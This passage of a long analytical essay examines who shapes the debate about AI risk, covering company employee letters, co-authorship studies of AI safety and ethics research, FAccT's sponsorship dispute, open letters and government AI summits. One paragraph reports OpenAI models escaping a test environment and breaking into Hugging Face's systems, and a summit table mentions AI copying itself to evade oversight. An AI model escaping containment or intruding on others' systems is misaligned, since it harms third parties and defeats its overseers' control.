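That support makes the letter weak evidence of dissent. OpenAI also endorsed it, and Altman said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also contains no request that any company slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". The letter does show that alarm about AI and willingness to build it coexist on a large scale in these companies,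 as in the hiring example.

The 70 public comments show substantial disagreement. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", which he thought made catastrophe much more likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Others were much less alarmed. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed harm to jobs, democracy and the environment among the dangers and called for binding regulation.

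So several framings survive inside the companies, including some that their managers don't promote. But 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, withheld their names even though their bosses supported the letter. They may have wanted privacy or doubted that the support would last. The roughly 96% of employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never heard of it or thought it too weak.

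A letter about military AI is clearer evidence of dissent, because its signatories opposed something their employers were reportedly considering. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their systems, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to allow its systems to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that work without human control, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly in talks to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

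### Do companies get attention because they know more?

Defenders of the companies can reply that company researchers are prominent because they are good, and that journalists and officials therefore have reason to listen to them. These researchers work with the most advanced models, often months before anyone else, and can see how millions of people use those models. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) refers to a 2024 study that found papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work.

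Strauss and colleagues provide some support for this. Company papers in their sample averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and the companies kept a large advantage in top-cited papers after the team allowed for topic. But the averages varied widely between companies, from 278 for OpenAI to 32 for Microsoft, which was about the same as the University of Washington's 30. Money and skilled researchers can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft has plenty of both. OpenAI's papers may get more attention because they describe famous models that outsiders can't examine.

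Outsiders can detect a breach caused by an AI company's models, but they may depend on the company to explain it. A week before "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realized its own testing was responsible. But OpenAI had the records of why its models had done it, and it decided how much of the explanation to publish.

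Expertise in one subject also doesn't always carry over to others. An engineer who trains models is well placed to say what they can do, but has no special knowledge of labour markets or elections, where the effects of AI also depend on how people and institutions respond. And a company can employ the best experts on a question but give them little reason to publish the answer.

Strauss and colleagues propose sharing data to separate skill from access. Companies would supply privacy-protected records of how their systems behave in use. Approved academics would see limited samples, and accredited auditors would see more. Companies that share records and researchers who investigate would have legal protection. If independent researchers with the same records chose the same topics as the companies and reached the same conclusions, that would be good evidence that the companies' prominence reflects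 skill.

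## Research conferences and citations: the separation of AI safety from AI ethics

Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, which makes the people who run them important gatekeepers. Two of the research communities that publish at conferences study what can go wrong with AI. AI safety researchers mainly look for technical ways to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, while AI ethics researchers mainly study bias, privacy, accountability and other effects on people. Within academia, the extinction framing is loosely associated with AI safety and the present-harms framing with AI ethics. A safety researcher who makes image classifiers more robust, for example, may have no opinion about extinction.

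If the two communities rarely work together, each can develop its own funders, reviewers and well-known experts, and few people in either will be able to check the other's claims.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues, most of them large conferences on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many irrelevant papers matched, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove more papers based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

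The researchers scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety matches was "pure safety", one with only ethics matches was "pure ethics", and anything in between was "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

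Homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind, was 83.1% among the 4,564 remaining authors. This figure needs to be compared with the homophily expected by chance, which depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. If the communities were equal in size and authors chose partners at random, homophily would be about 50%, but it would be 82% if one community contained 90% of the authors.

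Roytburg and Miller therefore used null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern under test. In one, they kept every link but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but chose the collaborators at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

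### What the 83.1% counts

More than half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) are mixed, while 1,233 are pure safety and 1,003 are pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller say that the 83.1% refers to collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this can't be right under their own definitions. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, a safety keyword in it would make the ethics author mixed, and an ethics keyword would make the safety author mixed. Two such people can never have a link, so homophily among exclusive authors would be 100% regardless of who worked with whom.

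The analysis most likely put each mixed author on whichever side they leaned towards, although the paper doesn't say so. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. These figures fit the 83.1% of links that are within one side if, in every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each, which leaves none for a separate group of mixed authors. If mixed authors were assigned this way, random pairing would put between 50% and 66% of links within one side, depending on how many of these authors went to each side.

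The method also produces some homophily by itself, because an author's label comes from their papers and co-authors share papers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, each author writes three papers and takes the majority label, and nobody chooses co-authors by field. Two authors who share one paper will still have the same label 62.5% of the time. The figure rises to 75% if they share two papers and 100% if they share all three. The null models can't correct for this, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

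The communities are probably separate, since 83.1% is high even by these standards, but it is closer to chance than it looks. The large mixed group gives some support to *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, in which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that two camps are a poor model of the debate. It isn't strong support, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation" and the ethics keywords include "copyright", so a safety researcher who mentions copyright once can be classified as mixed.

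### The authors who connect the two communities

When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 400 authors with the most collaborators, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Prominent authors therefore have a disproportionate share of the links between safety and ethics.

A more striking claim, in the paper's abstract, is that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields. The matching figure in the results is about authors, not papers. It comes from shortest paths, the smallest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The table gives the percentage of those paths that run through the best-connected authors:

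| Authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after deleting 200 leading authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths. Almost any network with a few highly connected members would show a similar concentration. The paper also calls the connections extremely fragile because the share carried by the top 1% falls to zero once 100 leading authors are removed, but the same happens in both null models. The share carried by the top 5% holds up slightly better in the real network than in the null models.

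The paper's figures on distance are more informative. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the share is even lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers. Part of the apparent gap between the two communities may therefore exist because ethics researchers are only loosely connected to each other.

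### What the two communities write about

Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact, since a safety researcher could read and cite ethics papers every week without writing one. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because they are hard to interpret, and people do often cite work to attack it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from two conferences, FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Conference committees had therefore chosen every ethics paper, while many of the safety papers were included because a company, institute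 or charity employed the author.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, a method almost completely absent from safety research. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models, a method that didn't appear in the ethics papers. But both communities worry about misleading benchmarks, models nobody can interpret, weak governance and malicious use. Their abstracts have also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this similarity may come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

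They describe four ways in which the communities can deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** people avoid the disagreement, often by saying they want to focus on technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** both sides attend the same events but talk past each other.
- **Critical bridging:** people state their differences openly and work together on shared problems.

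This classification includes a recommendation in favour of bridging, but no count of how often each category occurs. A low rate of co-authorship would fit any of the first three categories.

The separation is less visible in maps that define AI safety more broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts algorithmic fairness and gender bias as safety topics, which puts much of the research on both sides in a single field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that this field produced about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. American universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the largest producers, but Google produced the most highly cited articles, followed by Stanford and MIT. Readers who start with the most-cited work will therefore see Google's research more often than its share of all the articles would suggest.

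Two social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 prominent safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. Universities were at the centre of the network. The leading AI companies had written many of the papers, but surprisingly rarely with outsiders. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists by well-known safety researchers, so the network shows who collaborates within an approved canon. Other researchers objected that the selection left out hundreds of papers from fellowship programmes.

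### Citations to papers that companies fund

Citations can amplify a view because researchers look for important work partly by checking what others cite. Gnewuch and Ruas compared citations to papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Papers that acknowledged company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

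They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. That comparison is unfair to large groups because it divides each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 50 means that 50 papers have at least 50 citations each. For example, four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, which is 50% of the papers. Adding four more papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index only to 3, or 38% of the papers. There were about five times as many papers with public or charitable funding as with company funding, so the publicly and charitably funded papers would have scored lower even if people cited both equally.

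The medians don't have this problem, but they can't show that money caused the citations. Companies may fund researchers who were already famous, or pay for datasets and software that other researchers have to cite. The correlation between type of funding and citations was 0.133, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation (the paper reports 13.3%, but the correlation has to be squared).

The paper's title also describes company-funded research as more insular. Company-funded papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, by two percentage points, but the other two groups favour papers from their own group even more. None of these figures separate safety from ethics, so they can't show whether company money has made one more visible than the other.

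### How a conference chooses papers

Selection starts when authors decide whether a conference is likely to accept their work. FAccT's 2026 call for papers excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which would deter many people who write about future AI escaping human control. The same call invites papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". FAccT is therefore open to safety researchers who study existing systems and their social setting, but much less so to those who hold the extinction framing. The organisers reasonably want research that affects real systems, but the rule still favours some risk framings over others.

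Reviewers then select among the submissions. According to FAccT (2026), the conference received 985 papers and rejected 52 for breaking rules such as those on length. The organisers assigned papers to reviewers based on their subjects, their past publications and their bids for the papers they wanted to read. Three reviewers and a more senior "area chair" judged each paper. They accepted 109 at once and asked for revisions to 304, of which they later accepted 216.

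Many reviewers had reviewed for FAccT before or were submitting papers themselves, so the community largely judged its own work. Most academic review works this way. Specialists catch errors that outsiders would miss, but they also share assumptions about which questions matter. Separately, authors who revise a paper to satisfy reviewers may end up framing the problem as the reviewers do, an effect that belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

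FAccT accepted 325 papers, including 115 on evaluation, 40 on power and practice and 30 on law and policy. Testing whether reviewers favoured some subjects would also require the number of submissions in each, which FAccT did not publish. Wetts had the equivalent figures for press releases about climate change.

Company researchers do well at some large conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing involves a conflict of interest, and that these papers are disproportionately common at leading venues. According to the paper, this could reflect the quality of company research, the preferences of the venues, or both.

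### FAccT's dispute over sponsors

In 2021, FAccT published the paper on language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, even though Google was a sponsor of the conference. After Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader, had also left Google, the organisers suspended the sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, an organiser, told Times Higher Education (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*) that the suspension was in the community's best interests while the organisers revisited their policy.

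Some members thought the problem went well beyond Google. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, criticised FAccT for accepting an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics had funded the university team and agreed with it which questions the audit would cover, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. Young and colleagues argued that publication gave the product a seal of approval while the people it might harm had no voice. FAccT also published their criticism, which is some evidence against capture, though they would probably reply that institutions often absorb criticism without changing.

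FAccT's steering committee voted to reject money from Google and Meta for 2022, but accepted $75,000 each from Amazon, Sony AI and DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. The organisers then commissioned a review. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) worried that the committee might be rejecting only companies with recent scandals. They found that 18 of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft, and Barocas and Hildebrandt disclosed that Barocas was one of them.

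The review's accounts for 2022 show why the organisers found sponsorship hard to refuse. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's income, and companies supplied 71% of that. Registration fees brought in $187,000, about $150,000 less than the conference spent on the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and the parent organisation's fee. (The review puts the gap at nearly $200,000, but the items it lists add up to less.) The conference also spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants.

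Travel funding, like peer review, affects who takes part in a conference. A student from a poor country may get a paper accepted but be unable to afford the trip, and so miss meeting the professors and employers who could help with the next one. Refusing company money that would pay for such trips could therefore make a conference more independent but its attendees richer and whiter, which is the opposite of what many of FAccT's critics want. If the conference accepts the money, some people who distrust the company will stay away.

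FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now says that sponsors have no influence over papers, speakers or committees and can't choose how the conference spends their money. For $75,000, a sponsor gets its logo displayed, up to eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. The contact details may matter more than any control over papers, since they help companies hire people from the field that studies them.

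The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich thinks critics exaggerate the danger of industry funding for computer science conferences. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, he objected that the article offered no evidence of actual control. He said the conferences he had worked on paid their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras they could do without. FAccT did not fund itself this way in 2022.

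Foundation money would not remove the problem. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many foundations depend on technology fortunes and invest in the same companies, and that a conference would compete with civil society groups for foundation grants.

### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) included both communities in its name. It held its first conference in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD listed speakers including Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about losing control of AI, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Attendance was free, which removed one filter, but required an invitation. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people had to submit a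 statement of interest or propose a talk or poster.

A second conference in February 2026 drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Its size doesn't show whether people from the two communities began to work together. To find out, someone would have to check whether attendees later wrote more papers with people from the other community than similar rejected applicants did.

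IASEAI also selects which papers reach its audience. In July 2026 it published in its proceedings the study by Roytburg and Miller, who say that safety and ethics have split and recommend IASEAI as part of the remedy. A paper that found no split would have had less to offer that audience. Roytburg and Miller also note that IASEAI's own call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

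### Separation without gatekeepers

The two communities might be separate simply because they do different work. Someone who interviews people denied welfare by an algorithm has little need for a co-author who studies the internal circuits of a language model. The differences in method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found would produce high homophily even if conferences welcomed everyone and funding were unlimited. Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, so it's hard to know whether 83.1% is unusual.

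Different interests probably explain a lot of the separation, but less of it where the subjects overlap. If safety and ethics researchers who both study interpretability still avoid writing together, something else must be keeping them apart, such as separate funders, training, reviewers or personal hostility. The effect of specialist venues can be tested by excluding their papers. Three of the 12 venues in the data are specialist (FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning), and they supplied 1,461 of the 6,442 papers. If homophily stayed about the same in the other 4,981, the specialist venues could hardly be the main cause.

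The chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes most of the conflict to misunderstanding, especially the idea that the two fields must compete for a fixed supply of attention and money. If that is right, the conflict should be easier to resolve than one caused by incompatible interests. But the communities do compete for some things, such as a particular grant or a place on a panel, even if the total supply is growing.

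The separation between the two fields can also strengthen later selection, even if no gatekeeper caused the separation. In Holman and Bruner's model, funding misled a field whose members shared results but never argued about methods. A conference that assigns papers based on reviewers' past publications will seldom send a safety benchmark to an ethics researcher who thinks it measures the wrong thing, or a fairness audit to a safety researcher who thinks it misses the most dangerous behaviour. If a funder then triples one community's output, the people most likely to object won't be reviewing that work.

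## Open letters and government summits: how hosts and signatories set the agenda

Ministers and newspaper readers were more likely to encounter the debate about AI risk through two open letters in 2023 and the government summits that followed than through academic conferences, which mostly reach other researchers. Whoever drafts an open letter decides what hundreds of well-known people will appear to agree on. A summit's host has similar power over the title, the guests and the first draft of the closing statement.

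### The pause letter

In an open letter on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

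Yudkowsky and others had warned about uncontrollable AI for many years with far less attention. With the letter, Kahn (2023) could open a news report with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The headline of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also named Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, but a famous name attracts coverage whether or not that person helped write the text.

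Many of the scientists who signed did not share the letter's worst fears. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails asking early signatories for their reasons and got 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". At the other extreme, James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. The contributors all agreed that companies were moving too fast, and many wanted regulators or the public to notice. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, which fit the present-harms framing better than the extinction framing.

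Only 26% of the people emailed took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, so it is unclear how common such doubts were. But the replies show that the number of signatures can overstate support for a letter's framing even when nobody lies. Vardi wanted more caution and the institute feared catastrophe, both sincerely, and the newspapers correctly reported that both had signed the same text.

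### The one-sentence statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, had first proposed it, according to CNN (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the center initially showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it.

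More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the Future of Life Institute's earlier pause letter. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) identifies the famous signatories by their prizes, textbooks and citation counts, and notes that Meta's leaders were missing. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The institute had checked signatures less carefully at first, and pranksters had added the names of people who never signed.

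Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. For example, if 80% of researchers accept each of five claims, and their views on each claim are independent, only 33% accept all five, whereas a statement that makes one of those claims could attract 80%. The one-sentence statement also committed nobody to a remedy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models.

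Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. If he is right, the extinction framing became more visible partly because people who already believed it started to say so. Private opinions are hard to check, though, and a list of signatories leaves out everyone who was asked and declined. 350 signatures would mean near unanimity if the center approached 400 people, but very little if it approached 10,000. For the employees' letter of July 2026, company headcounts at least gave a rough idea of how many people could have signed.

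### Objections from AI ethics researchers

The pause letter cited the paper on large language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors responded with a joint statement. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). According to the summary on the DAIR Institute's page *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harm comes from what people and corporations do with automated systems now.

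One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities and a story about AI that suited the institute's backers. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, said that other important risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and Hendrycks later wrote of his own statement that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". That is a fair answer to anyone who accused them of not caring about present harms, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection that a small organisation had chosen the order of priorities and then used other people's authority to support it. The letter also brought some publicity to the present-harms framing, because Reuters and Fox Business reported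 the critics' views as a result of its fame.

### Who got into Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) treats such summits as governments' response to the pause letter. The dates fit, but the sudden success of ChatGPT could have prompted both the letter and the summits. The letters' organisers, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, were both on the guest list. The government also chose Bengio, who had signed both letters, to lead an international report on the science of AI safety, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament.

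Matt Clifford, who helped plan the 2023 AI Safety Summit, wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they called the summit a "closed door event" that was preoccupied with remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They wanted the communities and workers most exposed to AI to take part on equal terms.

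The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), partly supports the letter's signatories. It includes 40 companies and industry bodies but no trade unions, although union federations representing tens of millions of workers signed the letter. But the list also includes two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which also work on present harms. The letter's milder complaint, that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited", describes the list more accurately than the claim that the summit was closed.

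The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, was smaller. This table compares the Bletchley list with the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and counts the hosts among the governments:

| Kind of body | Bletchley Park | Seoul | At Seoul and previously at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Universities and civil society | 46 | 9 | 6 |
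| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | 15 |

Of the 50 bodies at Seoul, 44 had been at Bletchley. Seoul's smaller list favoured industry, whose share of the non-governmental bodies rose from just under half to two-thirds. The list did not obviously favour either side of the argument about extinction. AI Now, Mozilla and the Algorithmic Justice League were gone, but so was the Center for AI Safety, while the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute remained.

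The Paris summit was far larger. According to French background material from IEU Monitoring (2025), the organisers expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. Agence France-Presse's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025) mentions campaign groups and artists among those invited. The wider guest list let in many more views, but governments still had to agree on one closing text.

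### How the declarations changed

The next table draws on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), which includes the longer ministerial statement, and the Paris text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

| Summit | Main themes | Dangers named | Signatories | Notable absences |
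|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Safety of the most advanced AI | "Catastrophic" harm, loss of control, misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, bias | 28 countries and the EU | New Zealand, which attended and joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that deceives people or copies itself to evade oversight | 27 countries and the EU (ministerial statement) | China |
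| AI Action Summit, Paris | Access, innovation, jobs, sustainability, cooperation | Threats to reliable information, market concentration, inequality | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States and United Kingdom |

None of the three texts mentions extinction. Ministers in Seoul were in some ways more alarmed than the participants at Bletchley, since they described specific ways AI might escape oversight and agreed to work out when a risk becomes "severe". Sixteen companies also made safety commitments in Seoul. China took part in the discussions there, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but isn't among the signatories.

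The Paris text no longer mentioned catastrophic dangers. Governments praised the earlier summits in one sentence and presented trust and safety as conditions for enjoying AI's benefits. The text did cover some of what the Bletchley protesters had asked for, including AI's effects on workers and the power of a few large companies. Paris was also the first of these summits to discuss energy use. So "investment and development" is a slightly crude label for the Paris agenda, which also included parts of the present-harms framing.

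The encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit* reports that India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's themes were people, planet and progress. No summit since Bletchley had used the word "safety" in its title, though a title is much weaker evidence than a guest list or a declaration.

### Did the hosts make the difference?

The supply of experts can't have changed much in the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris. If 10% of a field leaves each year, as in the worked example of the 100 researchers, only about 12% of it turns over in that time. Of the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, 23 also signed the Paris statement. France, Germany, India, Japan and China all endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm when Britain was the host, then signed France's statement, which left it out. This suggests that many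 governments will sign any reasonable text the host proposes.

Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 offers another explanation. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Vance warned that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that too much regulation could kill the industry. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, credits the speech with changing the global debate.

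The dates don't support attributing the French summit's emphasis on action and adoption to the Trump administration. In May 2024, almost six months before Trump won the election, the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. A week before Vance spoke, France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, was promoting public debates that would show off "positive use cases" and "speed up adoption", according to Fortune (2025). Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout this period.

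The change of government helps explain the missing American signature, since the Biden administration had signed at both earlier summits. RTÉ reported that Trump was not sending the US AI Safety Institute to Paris. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quote a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". That could mean the text had too little on security or too much on regulation.

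Commercial interest clearly mattered. The French organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). But Britain had a commercial interest too. Sunak wanted the country to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, UKTN reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). At Seoul, ministers included low-power AI chips in their statement, a natural interest for South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK. Commercial interest therefore seems to be one of the reasons for the host's choice rather than a competing explanation.

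At Seoul, governments looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report, which was due before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement doesn't mention it. If they had learned by then that catastrophe was less likely, they would presumably have cited the evidence.

The comparison can't separate the host's effect from the date's, because both changed each time. A better test would compare the same host at two dates. The closest example is the G7 summit in France in June 2026, which is outside the series. The University of Toronto's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) gives the subject of a lunch with Macron, Trump and other leaders as a "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI. Macron was still the host, and "safe" now came first, but the title of a lunch is weak evidence.

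### The renamed institutes and the return of testing

Britain and the United States also renamed the institutes they had set up to test AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched around the time of the Bletchley summit, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

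Both governments evidently thought "safety" had become the wrong word, but the British name fits the security framing, while Lutnick's explanation fits the overstated-risk framing. The new names don't show whether the staff had changed their views or their work.

The US government then changed course. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding ways to break into software that the White House opposed the company's plan to give more customers access. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, but officials now began to discuss a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the renamed center was to review. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, sees this as an admission that the safety worries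 had been sound all along.

That reading goes a little far, because the officials were worried about hacking and national security, a narrower concern than human extinction. But the same president had scrapped the testing rules, and his administration still disliked Anthropic enough to be fighting it in court. A model that could do something alarming explains the reversal much better than a new government or a friendly lobby does.

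## News coverage of AI risk, compared with what researchers and the public think

Most people heard about the open letters and summit declarations from news organisations rather than reading them. Reporters and editors chose which dangers to mention and whom to quote. Critics often say that these choices have given human extinction far too much space. Checking that claim requires comparing the coverage with what researchers and the public believe.

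### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the summer of 2024, a University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%).

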